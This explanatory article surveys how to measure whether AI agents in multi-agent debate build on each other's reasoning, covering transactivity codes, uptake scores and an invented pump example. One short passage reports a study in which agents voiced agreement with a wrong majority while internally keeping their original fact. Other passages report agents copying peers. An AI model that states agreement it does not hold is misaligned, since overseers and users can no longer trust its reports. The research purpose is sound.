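# Measuring whether AI agents build on each other's reasoning in deliberation

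## What it means for AI agents to build on each other's reasoning

Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several AI agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. Each agent is a large language model, a program that produces text, working from its own instructions. Developers have applied it to mathematics, medical questions, policy analysis and the grading of other models' work, hoping that reading each other's reasons will help the agents catch mistakes and combine what each has worked out. Whether the agents do this is a separate question from whether the group's answer is right. Researchers study it with process scores, which are numbers that describe how a discussion went. The main concept is transactivity, a term from research on human learning for the degree to which one speaker's reasoning operates on another's. There is no standard measure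 of transactivity for AI agents yet.

### How a debate runs

The procedure goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, who had several copies of a language model propose answers and argue over them for several rounds to reach a common one. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, followed that design and spelled out its steps:

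1. Each agent receives the question by itself and writes an answer with its reasons.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with its own previous response and those of the other agents. The prompt tells it to use "the reasoning from other agents as additional advice", to examine its own solution and theirs, and to give an updated answer.
3. Step 2 runs a fixed number of times, twice in these experiments.
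4. A majority vote over the last answers decides the group's answer.

Each revision therefore has three inputs:

*new response = model(question, own previous response, peers' previous responses)*

Peers can contribute only through their responses. Removing these responses while keeping the other two inputs gives a reflection control, a matched run in which an agent reconsiders its answer without seeing any peer's message.

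Designs vary considerably around this core. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of the procedure. Their own definition requires two or more AI agents that discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single agent reflecting on its own work and a pipeline that only passes results from one agent to the next. Of the 151 designs they counted, 47.0% have the agents write simultaneously and 42.4% have them write one after another. Most (72.2%) send every message to every other agent, and 86.1% pass messages on word for word. Among the designs with a formal rule for ending the debate, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% wait for consensus.

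When agents write simultaneously, each message can respond only to earlier rounds, so two neighbouring messages in a transcript may seem to answer each other even though neither agent had read the other's message.

The standard instructions don't require an agent to use any particular point a peer made. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider standard debate closer to answer sharing than to targeted deliberation. They add a stage before each revision in which every agent writes advice to each of the others about the recipient's current reasoning. A group of four agents writes twelve such messages per stage, which the recipients can still ignore.

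### Why a right answer or a consensus does not settle it

A group of agents can outperform its members even if they never exchange reasons. If agents answer independently and their mistakes are spread over different wrong answers, the right answer may still get the most votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared nine variants of debate with a vote over five agents' first answers, taken without discussion, on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best debate variant 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Much of the vote's lead with Qwen comes from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and no debate variant scored above 84%. On five of the seven benchmarks, at least one debate variant did slightly better than the vote. Both models are also small by current standards. Still, a group's gain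 over a single agent is weak evidence of shared reasoning if most of that gain appears before any agent has read another's message.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why discussion might add so little. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for each response it saw giving that answer. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is then a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can move belief towards or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero. Agents in the model only count each other's answers and don't consider the reasons for them, so the theorem doesn't establish how far real agents go beyond counting.

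A wrong answer also leaves open whether agents built on each other's reasoning, because an agent can reach one by following a peer's flawed argument step by step. Wynn and colleagues found that agents that changed their answers went from correct to incorrect more often than the other way round. On a test of common-sense questions, all ten of the group compositions they tried scored lower after debate than a simple vote over first answers. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so the rates may not carry over to current models.

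Agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons, so consensus does not by itself show that they built on each other's reasoning. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the case of three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates a receptor in the heart, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. These explanations exclude each other, yet a vote would be unanimous. Wang and Yang also compared the reasoning steps of agents that gave the same answer. On 499 medical questions, one round of debate lowered the average similarity of those steps modestly, from 0.801 to 0.769, while outright contradictions between them became rarer. The fall in contradictions is less certain than the drop in similarity, because the count left out questions on which no two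 agents agreed. Under a worst-case assumption about those questions, the debating agents contradict each other more than agents that never talked.

Agents can also voice agreement without being persuaded. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer to the agent under test while researchers read its internal activity. In all four models, some of the agents that gave in to the majority still represented the fact behind their original answer. Agents may also agree because they simply copy each other. That would fit the finding in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) that unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in a reflection control.

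### An invented example: two pumps

In the following invented discussion, three agents, A, B and C, advise a buyer who must choose between pump X and pump Y. The agents take turns. Each turn is one message by one agent, which has already read everything that came before.

| Turn | Agent | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Pump X costs 900 and pump Y costs 1,200, so buy X. |
| 2 | B | Building on A's great point, X is better because it is cheaper. |
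| 3 | C | X needs a 100 filter every year and Y needs none. |
| 4 | A | Adding C's filters to my price, X costs 1,400 over five years, so Y wins. |
| 5 | B | I agree with everyone, Y. |
| 6 | C | A's sum assumes five years; under three years X is still cheaper. |

The arithmetic is correct. Five filters add 500 to the price of X, and the two pumps cost the same at exactly three years. Which of the six turns build on another agent's reasoning?

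Readers who go by wording will pick turn 2, where B says it is building on A's point, while those who look for changed minds will pick turns 4 and 5, where A and B move from X to Y. In turn 6, the speaker finds an assumption in A's sum and works out what follows without it. This looks like close engagement, although it partly undoes A's conclusion. The rest of the discussion depends on turn 3, even though that turn doesn't mention any other agent.

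### Three claims in one phrase

These readers can all be right, because "genuinely builds on" can mean different things. It can mean that an agent's text connects to a peer's reasoning, that the connection adds something, or that the reasoning changed the agent's conclusion. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

The transcript is nearly enough to establish a connection, which requires the message, the earlier message, and a record that the agent received the earlier one. It is harder to tell whether the connection is to a peer's reasoning or only to the peer or its answer. Turn 4 takes up C's filters, while turn 5 takes up everyone's answer but none of their reasons. Simple counts are bad at making this distinction. The "peer-reference rate" in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) counts a reference when a message mentions another agent together with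 one of four stance words (agree, disagree, challenge or support). For the pump discussion the rate would be zero, since turns 2, 4 and 6 name a peer without a stance word and turn 5 has a stance word without a name. If B had written "I agree with Agent A" in turn 5, the rate would rise even though the message contained no more reasoning.

Some systems have the agents declare the connection themselves. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) defines fourteen labelled moves for agents, including EXTEND, which means building on another idea. Such a label makes a discussion easier to follow, but it is no stronger as evidence than B's opening words in turn 2, because B could label that turn EXTEND and still only repeat A.

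Testing for addition means comparing a turn with everything already in the discussion. Turn 2 adds nothing, because A's price comparison already contained B's whole argument. Turn 4 is an addition because A combines the purchase prices from turn 1 with the filter cost from turn 3 to get a five-year total, which neither turn gives. Turn 3 is harder to judge. The filter cost is new and bears on A's conclusion, but C does not explain how, so the verdict depends on whether C must state the link or the reader may infer it. The comparison should also cover the agent's own earlier messages, including any answer it wrote before the discussion began, because a point it had already made on its own may be new to its peers but did not come from them. These comparisons require judgement, and coding schemes from research on learning and argument provide rules for it. A mistaken addition still counts as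 an addition, so accuracy needs a separate check.

Influence on the conclusion is a causal claim, and Batra and colleagues hold that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed an agent's decision. Turn 4 looks like a clear case, because A favoured X and switched to Y after C brought up the filters. But A might have thought of running costs unaided if someone had simply asked it to look again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that 37% of answers on disputed questions changed with no peer message in view. Showing influence requires comparing runs that start A from the same first answer, with and without C's message, and repeating them often enough to average out the randomness in the model's output.

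Even a clear difference between those runs would not show whether B used A's reasoning, because a message can contain both an answer and the reasons for it. B may have switched in turn 5 because of A's arithmetic, or only because A now favoured Y. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need a further run in which B sees A's new choice without the arithmetic.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment showing that connection and influence don't always occur together in practice. In each discussion, six agents with Korean citizen profiles, three on each side of a policy question, debated for three rounds. In discussions run with GPT-6-sol, two other language models rated reciprocity, meaning whether a turn responds to the other speakers, and the average rose from 0.70 in the opening round to 0.94 in the last. Between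 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides. The transcripts read like a lively and persuasive debate.

Jang and colleagues then reran the rooms with each agent seeing only its own past turns. In five of the six models they tested, the rooms ended on average in nearly the same place. Rooms in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high on reciprocity as rooms in which 47% did. Peers' messages shifted about a third of an agent per room beyond what rerunning alone would produce, mostly on the one question that had divided the agents from the start. The agents also changed sides easily. About half did so when nothing reminded them of their starting position, but far fewer did after a one-line restatement of it. Peers may well matter more where agents hold firmer views or where one agent has found a checkable error.

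An agent can also be right to keep its position after considering another agent's reasoning. Suppose C's claim about the filters had been false, and A had replied that the manual for X lists no filter. A would have connected to C's reasoning, added a relevant fact and rightly kept its own conclusion. A measure that credited only changed positions would score that reply low and B's turn 5 high.

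## Transactivity codes, from moral discussion to novelty and reference

Researchers who code for transactivity look at what a speaker does with another speaker's reasoning, whether or not anyone changes position afterwards. The psychologists Marvin Berkowitz and John Gibbs developed the earliest scheme and finished a coding manual in 1979. They were trying to explain why moral reasoning became more advanced in some pairs of students after a series of discussions, but not in others.

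Berkowitz (1980), in *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development*, recounts how he and Gibbs arrived at the idea of transactive discussion. An earlier coding scheme had looked for confusion and contradiction, which theorists expected to see when a person's way of reasoning was about to change. These made up only about 4% of what the students did, too little for a meaningful comparison. Berkowitz and Gibbs then compared transcripts from pairs who had advanced with those from pairs who had not, looking for attempts to compare, contradict or combine positions. They took the word "transactive" from the philosopher John Dewey, who wanted a term for relations in which both parties act on each other simultaneously.

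### What counts as a transact

Berkowitz defines transactive behaviour as "a cognitive operation upon another's reasoning" that a speaker performs while trying to resolve, explain or understand a difference in reasoning. *How transactivity in learner group talk affects collective knowledge construction* (McNair, 2026) follows Berkowitz and Gibbs's 1983 paper in defining it more briefly as reasoning that operates on the reasoning of another. A single contribution that meets the definition is called a transact.

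Berkowitz separates a speaker's choice, the action they favour, from the justification they give for it. A response is a transact only if it concerns the justification. In the pump discussion, "buy X" is A's choice and the lower price is A's justification. An agent that answered "No, buy Y" would disagree with A without addressing A's reasoning, so its answer would not be a transact.

The speaker also has to show the operation openly. "I understand what you mean" does not qualify, because it asserts understanding without demonstrating it. It would qualify if the speaker added what they had understood, for instance that the value of life should settle the matter. In one of Berkowitz's examples, two students discuss mercy killing, and one argues that laws exist to help people. The other replies "OK, I agree" and calls it "a nice way to put it". Berkowitz classes the exchange as non-transactive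 because the second student never shows that they understood the reasoning.

The coding unit is everything one speaker says between two meaningful contributions from the other. Interjections such as "uh-huh" don't end a unit, because listeners mostly use them to invite the speaker to continue. AI agents write whole messages, so unit boundaries are easier to find. But one long message can contain a paraphrase, a question and a criticism, which would each be a different type of transact.

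### The eighteen types

The types differ mainly in what the speaker does to the reasoning. In a representational transact the speaker restates it, in an eliciting transact they ask for more of it, and in an operational transact they take it apart, change it, extend it or combine it with something else. Three types are hybrids of these. Fiacco, Haan and colleagues, in *Taking Transactivity Detection to a New Level*, call the operational kind higher-order and the representational and eliciting kinds lower-order, because restating or requesting an argument does not transform it.

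Each type is also either competitive or non-competitive. In competitive transacts, the speaker is arguing over who is right, and this includes making concessions as well as attacks. In non-competitive transacts, the speaker looks for common ground or adds to what the partner has said. A transact can focus on the partner's reasoning, the speaker's own, or both. Clarifying one's own position can be a transact if it responds to the partner's confusion or criticism.

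The table lists all eighteen types. The examples are invented and come from a different conversation about the two pumps.

| Focus | Transact | Level | Mode | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | Feedback request | Eliciting | Non-competitive | Do you accept my point about the price? |
| Own reasoning | Clarification | Operational | Non-competitive | No, by "cheaper" I meant the purchase price. |
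| Own reasoning | Competitive clarification | Operational | Competitive | I never claimed that price is all that matters. |
| Own reasoning | Refinement | Operational | Competitive | Given your filters, X is cheaper only for the first three years. |
| Partner's reasoning | Paraphrase | Representational/eliciting | Non-competitive | So you prefer X because it costs less to buy? |
| Partner's reasoning | Justification request | Eliciting | Non-competitive | Why should price decide it? |
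| Partner's reasoning | Completion | Representational/operational | Non-competitive | (Finishing the partner's sentence) ... so we would save 300. |
| Partner's reasoning | Extension | Operational | Non-competitive | If cost decides it, we should count electricity too. |
| Partner's reasoning | Competitive paraphrase | Representational/operational | Competitive | So you would choose a pump by its price tag alone. |
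| Partner's reasoning | Contradiction | Operational | Competitive | You want the lowest total cost, yet you leave out the filters. |
| Partner's reasoning | Reasoning critique | Operational | Competitive | You are assuming that both pumps last equally long. |
| Partner's reasoning | Competitive extension | Operational | Competitive | Would you buy a broken pump if it cost 50? |
| Partner's reasoning | Counter-consideration | Operational | Competitive | X breaks the building's noise limit, whatever it costs. |
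| Both | Juxtaposition | Representational | Non-competitive | You are going by price and I am going by upkeep. |
| Both | Common ground/integration | Operational | Non-competitive | Your prices and my filter costs together give us a five-year total. |
| Both | Dyad paraphrase | Representational | Non-competitive | We both think that total cost should decide. |
| Both | Competitive juxtaposition | Representational | Competitive | X is cheaper to buy, I grant you, but it still needs filters. |
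| Both | Comparative critique | Operational | Competitive | Your comparison is weaker than mine because it ignores upkeep. |

Ten of the eighteen types are purely operational, and seven of those are competitive. This fits the setting, since the researchers had paired students with contrasting views and asked them to change each other's minds. AI agents that all start from the same answer would have less reason to use those seven types.

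A coder first compares a contribution with short statements of each type's purpose, looking for a match. The statement for competitive extension is "Would you go to this implausible extreme with your reasoning?" One of the manual's examples comes from a discussion of Heinz, a character who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife. A student argues that stealing is not morally wrong if Heinz feels it is the best thing to do. The partner asks what would follow if somebody thought it best to climb onto a campus building and shoot everyone wearing a hat. The partner is applying the first student's principle to a case that neither would accept.

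The coder then checks the match against notes on similar types. In a competitive extension, the objection must come from within the partner's reasoning, and the speaker must at least imply that the result is unacceptable. An objection from outside that reasoning is a counter-consideration.

Berkowitz was unsure whether the lower-order types belonged in the scheme. He describes the eliciting type as unorthodox because it only requests more reasoning, and early data suggested that purely descriptive transacts were not associated with moral development. He kept coding these types until better data came in. Training students as peer counsellors had increased only their representational transacts, so a total count of transacts could rise without any increase in operational ones.

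His examples show the same uncertainty. In one, two students discuss whether a plantation owner should help a runaway slave. One asks "Why did you say no?" and then finishes the other's sentence, which seems to match the justification request and the completion in the table. Berkowitz still treats the exchange as non-transactive, arguing that the students only take turns presenting their own positions.

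### The two-part rule and the pump discussion

Later researchers wanted computers to do the coding, so they needed a simpler scheme than one with eighteen types. According to Fiacco and colleagues, these researchers reduced the scheme to two requirements. The speaker must attempt to reason, and must refer to ideas or concepts from earlier in the conversation. Coders typically record each requirement as met or not met.

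*transactive turn = shows reasoning and refers to an earlier idea*

Definitions of transactivity vary in their exact wording. In an OECD chapter on classroom discussion, Rosé, Clarke and Resnick require a connection to reasoning that someone has already expressed, so a link to an idea stated without reasoning would not be enough. They also let students connect to their own earlier reasoning. Under that rule, an AI agent in a standard debate could continue its own argument, ignore everyone else, and still have every turn after its first count as transactive. To measure whether agents build on each other, coders have to require that the earlier reasoning came from another agent.

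The next table applies the two-part rule, with that requirement, to the original pump discussion. It also applies a strict operational rule, which requires an agent to visibly change, test or combine another agent's reasoning.

| Turn | What the agent does | Shows reasoning | Refers to a peer's idea | Two-part rule | Strict operational rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A argues for X on price | Yes | No | Fail | Fail |
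| 2 | B credits A and repeats the argument | Yes | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | C reports the cost of filters | Unclear | No | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | A adds C's filters to the price and switches to Y | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | B agrees with everyone | No | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| 6 | C questions A's five-year assumption | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |

The two rules give different results for turn 2. B gives a reason ("because it is cheaper") and refers to A's point, which satisfies both parts of the simpler rule. But B only repeats A's reason, without changing it or adding to it, so in Berkowitz and Gibbs's scheme the turn would at most be a paraphrase.

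Paraphrases arguably deserve some credit, because people who restate an argument in their own words have usually had to follow it, and their partner can then correct any misunderstanding. This reasoning is weaker for an AI agent, which has the peer's message in its input and can reproduce the argument by changing a few words.

Turn 6 is clearly a reasoning critique, and turn 4 comes closest to an integration. But turn 4 passes only if the coder treats turn 3 as reasoning. In turn 3, C stated a fact without drawing a conclusion, but the fact counts against A's argument for X, so it can serve as a reason. A coder who required an explicit conclusion there would have to fail turn 4 too.

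Turn 3 does not clearly qualify as a counter-consideration. Berkowitz requires the speaker to demonstrate the operation openly, but C mentions neither A nor the price, and could have written the same sentence without having read turn 1. It might still count because the point about the filters doesn't fit A's argument, and Berkowitz allows a transact to refer to the partner's reasoning implicitly.

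Three of the six turns pass the two-part rule and two pass the strict one. The gap would be much wider if every agent after the first thanked the previous speaker and restated the same argument, because nearly all turns would then pass the two-part rule and none would pass the strict one.

Fiacco and colleagues had a related problem with human writers. Nearly 80% of the 3,415 replies they collected from 198 master's students on a leadership course satisfied the two-part rule, too many to distinguish one student from another. They attributed the high rate to the students and the assignment, and replaced the rule with ratings on three dimensions. The instructions probably contributed, since each student had to respond to at least three classmates. Prompting debating agents to examine each other's solutions and explain their answers could raise the pass rate in the same way.

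### Social modes

Another approach is to code how speakers treat each other's contributions separately from the quality of their reasoning. *A Framework to Analyze Argumentative Knowledge Construction in Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning* (Weinberger and Fischer, 2006) does this with four dimensions: participation, epistemic activity (how learners work on the content of the task), argumentation and social mode. Social mode is the dimension that concerns transactivity.

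*Supporting CSCL with Automatic Corpus Analysis Technology* (Dönmez, Rosé and colleagues, 2005) describes five transactivity codes. The codes come from a project in which groups of three students in Munich used a psychological theory to explain cases such as a student's reaction to failing a test.

- **Externalisation:** a speaker puts forward their own thoughts without referring to a partner's contribution or asking for anything. Turns 1 and 3 fit here.
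- **Elicitation:** a speaker asks a question or tries to provoke a response. No pump turn does this.
- **Quick consensus building:** a speaker accepts what a partner said in order to get on with the task, as B does in turn 5.
- **Integration-oriented consensus building:** a speaker takes over, combines and applies the partners' perspectives. This describes turn 4.
- **Conflict-oriented consensus building:** a speaker disagrees with a partner's perspective, modifies it or replaces it, as C does in turn 6.

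Turn 2 is harder to code. It fits quick consensus building better than taking over A's perspective, because B repeats A's reason without combining it with anything or applying it to anything new. But the definition refers to the speaker's purpose, and a coder can only guess from the text whether B accepted the argument or just wanted to move on. If B is an AI agent, it is also unclear what accepting an argument or wanting to move on would mean.

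Researchers often rank these modes by how transactive they are. McNair, who credits the levels to earlier work by Stephanie Teasley, describes them as ascending from externalisation to conflict-oriented consensus building. On that ranking, turn 6 scores higher than turn 4, although A did at least as much with C's contribution in turn 4 as C did with A's in turn 6. A bare "No, Y is better" could also receive the top code, since disagreement is enough to qualify. It would not count under Berkowitz and Gibbs's scheme, because it rejects a choice without addressing the justification. Social modes separate acceptance from integration better than the two-part rule does, but a turn can be coded as a high mode even if the speaker did not work on a peer's reasoning.

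### Scoring novelty and reference separately

In *Transactivity and Knowledge Co-Construction in Collaborative Problem Solving*, Vogel, Weinberger and colleagues object to the broad definition of transactivity as learners building on each other's contributions. They point out that, in an extreme case, learners could meet this definition by taking turns paraphrasing the same contributions without making any progress, and Turn 2 is a small example of this.

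Their other objection is that researchers working with so broad a definition measure transactivity by picking specific activities, such as criticising an argument. If students who criticise each other learn more, researchers cannot tell from such a measure whether the cause is the students' connection to a partner or the careful thinking that criticism demands.

McNair's recordings of two groups of students on an English course give some support to the worry about progress. She looked for explicit reasoning, links between speakers and "cognitive openness" (a flexible stance that leaves room for other views). She then looked for signs that the group was developing knowledge together, such as a new idea or a speaker changing their view. Transactive talk made this development possible but did not guarantee it. The study is small and qualitative, so it illustrates the gap between transactive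 talk and progress without showing how common it is. Openness would also be awkward to code in AI agents, because McNair identifies it partly from hedges such as "perhaps". An agent can add a hedge to any message, and the criticism in turn 6 contains none.

Vogel and colleagues propose defining transactivity by two features, novelty and reference. Reference keeps contributions connected to each other, and novelty brings in ideas for the group to work with. One contribution can have both, although they expect more of one to usually mean less of the other. They also expect the best ratio of novelty to reference to change during a discussion. Novelty would dominate at the start, the two would be in balance while learners debate their arguments, and reference would outweigh novelty as learners work towards a consensus. Vogel and colleagues do not give a formula for the ratio.

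In the pump discussion, turns 1 and 3 have novelty without reference, turns 2 and 5 have reference without novelty, and turns 4 and 6 have both. (B's change of side in turn 5 is new, but the argument was already settled in favor of Y in turn 4.) Requiring both features therefore selects the same turns as the strict operational rule and excludes the empty repetition in turn 2. Vogel and colleagues also treat transactivity as an alternation of novelty and reference over the course of a discussion, so C's filter cost in turn 3 can count as the new material that A takes up in turn 4. Under both turn-by-turn rules, C gets no credit for it.

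Separate totals for novelty and reference can mislead, however. Suppose C keeps stating new facts and B repeats each one. Half the turns would have novelty and half would have reference, but neither speaker would have built on the other's reasoning. To catch this, coders would need to record how often both features occur in the same turn, or whether a later turn does more with the new material than repeat it.

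Vogel and colleagues also report an experiment, led by Miguel Angel Rejon, on whether the two features respond to different kinds of help. In the experiment, 154 students worked in pairs on a problem case in a text chat for 30 minutes. Some pairs could choose from a menu of sentence openers for reference, such as "What you just wrote is…". Others had openers for novelty, such as "A new idea about this problem case is…", and the remaining pairs had both kinds or neither. Coders then assigned each message to one of the five social modes.

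Neither kind of opener changed the total number of messages, but the two kinds affected different modes. Pairs with reference openers wrote fewer externalisations than pairs without them (11.5 against 15.7 on average) and fewer messages of quick consensus building (4.2 against 6.4), but more messages of integration-oriented consensus building (6.3 against 4.4). They also used almost 80% more words for conflict-oriented consensus building. Pairs with novelty openers wrote fewer conflict-oriented messages (4.0 against 6.1). Combining the two kinds had no additional effect.

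This is some evidence that novelty and reference are worth treating separately, at least when designing prompts. It doesn't validate them as scores, because the coders recorded social modes rather than rating either feature directly. An opener such as "What you just wrote is…" may also have led coders to choose a mode that involves reference, whatever the student wrote after it.

A turn can show both novelty and reference without containing any reasoning. Suppose C had written, "The pump A mentioned also comes in green." This refers to A's contribution and adds a fact, but C has not reasoned about anything. Vogel and colleagues may accept this result, since they want to separate transactivity from the thinking that particular activities involve. But anyone measuring whether agents build on each other's reasoning has to code reasoning as well.

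A turn can contain reference, novelty and reasoning and still fail to build on a peer's reasoning. Suppose B had written in turn 5, "I agree with C about the filters. Y is also quieter, so buy Y." B refers to a peer, adds new content and gives a reason for a conclusion. But the argument about noise doesn't depend on the filters, and it would be the same if B deleted the first sentence. In turn 4, by contrast, A would have no five-year total and no reason to switch to Y without C's filters. A coder can only detect this difference by tracing which earlier content the new reasoning uses.

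## Uptake measures and codes for argument moves

Uptake occurs when a contribution uses something an earlier speaker contributed, whether or not any reasoning is involved, so it is broader than transactivity. In turn 5 of the pump discussion, B adopts A's answer but none of A's reasons, which is uptake but not a transact.

### From classroom research to word counts

*Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (Hicke, Masand and colleagues, 2023) credits James Collins with introducing the concept of uptake in 1982, in work on how teachers respond to students. Martin Nystrand and colleagues later used it in research on dialogic teaching, in which students' ideas help steer the lesson. In this tradition, a teacher shows high uptake by following up a student's contribution with a question or an elaboration. Finding such moments by hand is slow and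 expensive.

In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a measure of uptake that a computer can learn without hand-coded examples. To test it, they collected expert ratings of 2,246 exchanges from American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons, each consisting of a student's utterance of at least five words and the teacher's reply. Three raters, from a pool of 13 with experience in teaching and classroom observation, rated each exchange low, mid or high based on how much the teacher showed that they were following the student. When a student explained a subtraction, the raters gave "Why did we take away 10?" a high rating. They gave a mid rating to praise such as "That's a good thought" and a low rating to a teacher who just called on someone else.

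The raters often disagreed. The rank correlation between one rater and the mean of the other two averaged 0.474, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship.

Demszky and colleagues first tried measures of repetition and similarity. One of the simplest, the share of the student's words that reappear in the teacher's reply, did best. It had a correlation of 0.523 with the ratings, compared with 0.390 for one method based on the meaning of whole utterances.

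The pump discussion shows why word overlap is still a poor guide to building on a peer's reasoning. If we ignore words such as "and" and count each word once, turn 4 repeats four of the eight words in turn 3, while turn 2 repeats only one of the seven in turn 1. Overlap ranks the two turns correctly only because B happened to choose different words. If B had written "A is right, pump X costs less than pump Y, so buy X", B would have repeated five of the seven words and still added nothing.

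Speakers also share words that they would have used anyway. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI* (2026), a study of language learners in spoken dialogue, accounts for this by having each learner give a monologue before the dialogue, as a baseline for judging which words the learner adopted from the partner. For AI agents, the answer each one writes before the discussion could serve as this baseline.

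### Scoring a reply by how well it fits

Demszky and colleagues' main measure treats uptake as dependence. If nobody could tell a teacher's actual reply from a reply picked at random, they argue, there can be no uptake. The method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of an utterance and its actual reply. They used 259,000 pairs from classrooms, online tutoring and telephone conversations.
2. For each utterance, pick three other replies at random from the same source.
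3. Train a classifier to predict whether a given reply is the actual one. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018.
4. Give the trained classifier a new pair and record the probability it assigns to the reply being the actual one.

The formula behind this is a pointwise version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are the replies people make to a particular utterance and the replies they make in general. "Pointwise" means that the formula scores a single reply instead of averaging over all of them:

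*pJSD(t, s) = ½ [log P(t, s) + average of log(1 − P(t′, s))] + log 2*

In this formula, *s* is the earlier utterance, *t* is the reply to it, and *t′* is a random reply. *P* is the probability that a reply is the actual one. (The published formula has a minus sign before the ½, which would give an indistinguishable reply a score above zero.)

If the classifier doesn't distinguish the actual reply from random ones and assigns each a probability of 0.5, the score is 0. If it assigns the actual reply 0.9 and the random ones 0.1, the score is 0.59, close to the maximum of about 0.69. A bland reply assigned 0.3, with the random ones still at 0.1, scores 0.04. The term for random replies is the same for every reply to a given utterance, so Demszky and colleagues use *P(t, s)* as the score.

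The dependence measure correlated with the expert ratings at 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement on word overlap. A version of BERT trained directly on the ratings reached 0.618. The dependence measure was better than word overlap at recognising answers, reformulations and completions of the other speaker's sentence, which can respond closely to an utterance without repeating much of it.

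Both measures missed some of the uptake that matters most for reasoning. In one exchange, a student pointed out that the teacher had written a one instead of a two. The teacher agreed, thanked the student and then revised an estimate. The raters put this reply in the top quarter for uptake, but both measures put it in the bottom quarter.

Demszky and colleagues also compared the scores with ratings of teaching quality and student satisfaction in three datasets. The dependence measure had small positive correlations with all the outcomes. Word overlap did about as well or slightly better in spoken lessons, but had no significant correlation with either outcome in written one-to-one tutoring. They suggest that repeating a student's words helps a whole class hear them, whereas in writing both people can assume that the other has read the message. If that is right, repetition should also be of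 little use between AI agents that exchange written messages.

Applying the measure to AI agents would require a different choice of random replies. If they came from debates on other questions, the classifier could succeed by recognising the topic. Turn 3 would then score well as a reply to turn 2 because both are about pumps, even though C makes no use of what B wrote. Drawing the random replies from other runs on the same question would remove this shortcut. A re-paired baseline, which is the score a turn gets when coded against a message its author never saw, uses the same idea.

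The classifier also processes only one earlier utterance at a time, but Turn 4 combines material from two turns. It cuts the utterance and the reply to 120 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and agents often write much longer messages. Even if these problems were solved, a high score would show only that a reply fits a particular message unusually well, not that the agent would have written something else without that message.

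### Uptake graphs

An uptake graph can show a turn that draws on several earlier ones. Suthers, Dwyer and colleagues (2010) developed the method in *A Framework for Conceptualizing, Representing, and Analyzing Distributed Interaction* for online groups whose members read and write at different times. They define uptake as taking aspects of earlier events as relevant to what one is doing now, which can include adopting someone's way of arranging notes or just paying attention to a message. On this view, uptake is a relationship between acts, so a coder cannot identify it from one message alone.

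The analyst first chooses which events, such as writing or reading a message, become the nodes of a graph. The analyst then adds an edge for each contingency, which is an observable sign that one event may have enabled or influenced another. For example, editing a note is contingent on someone having created it. Other signs are closeness in time, placement on the screen, repeated words and related meaning. Finally, the analyst judges which edges, taken together, are good evidence of uptake. Suthers and colleagues stress that a contingency does not by itself imply uptake, and that several kinds supporting the same conclusion are more convincing than one. They are particularly cautious about related meaning, because an analyst who already believes that uptake occurred may read the connection into the text.

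In one of their examples, two students were investigating the cause of a disease on Guam. One had written a note about how long people must be exposed to the island's environment to fall ill. She then opened her partner's note about environmental factors, and less than two minutes later added a comment to it that used phrases from both notes. The log of what she opened, the timing and the shared phrases support the claim that she combined her own information with her partner's. However, the analysis is laborious. The graph for this one session had about 180 events and 220 contingencies, even though it covered only the activity relevant to one idea in the students' final essays.

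The graph of the pump discussion has six nodes, one for each turn, and four sets of edges pointing back to earlier turns:

- **Turn 2 to turn 1.** B names A, writes immediately afterwards and gives the same reason.
- **Turn 4 to turns 1 and 3.** A mentions "C's filters" and "my price", and the total of 1,400 requires a number from each turn.
- **Turn 5 to turn 4.** B claims to agree with everyone, but A is the only other agent to have chosen Y.
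- **Turn 6 to turn 4.** C names A's sum and questions its five-year assumption.

Turn 3 has no firm edge to an earlier turn, only closeness in time and a shared topic. But turn 4 has an edge to turn 3, and turns 5 and 6 have edges to turn 4, so the graph shows turn 3's importance. It also shows that no later turn uses turn 2. The graph contains what Suthers and colleagues call a round trip, in which C contributes the filter cost, A transforms it into a five-year total, and C responds to the result.

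The evidence for using round trips as a process score is weak. Suthers and colleagues counted them in an experiment in which some pairs were more likely than others to reach the same conclusion. The number of round trips may have differed between the experimental groups (p = 0.065), but a later comparison of pairs that had converged with pairs that had not did not support round trips as an explanation for convergence.

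Some of the evidence is easier to collect for AI agents, because a log can record exactly which messages each agent received. The analyst can then rule out edges between messages written at the same time. But when every agent receives every message, receiving one is weak evidence of using it. Shared phrases are also weaker evidence for AI agents, because copies of the same model may produce the same wording independently.

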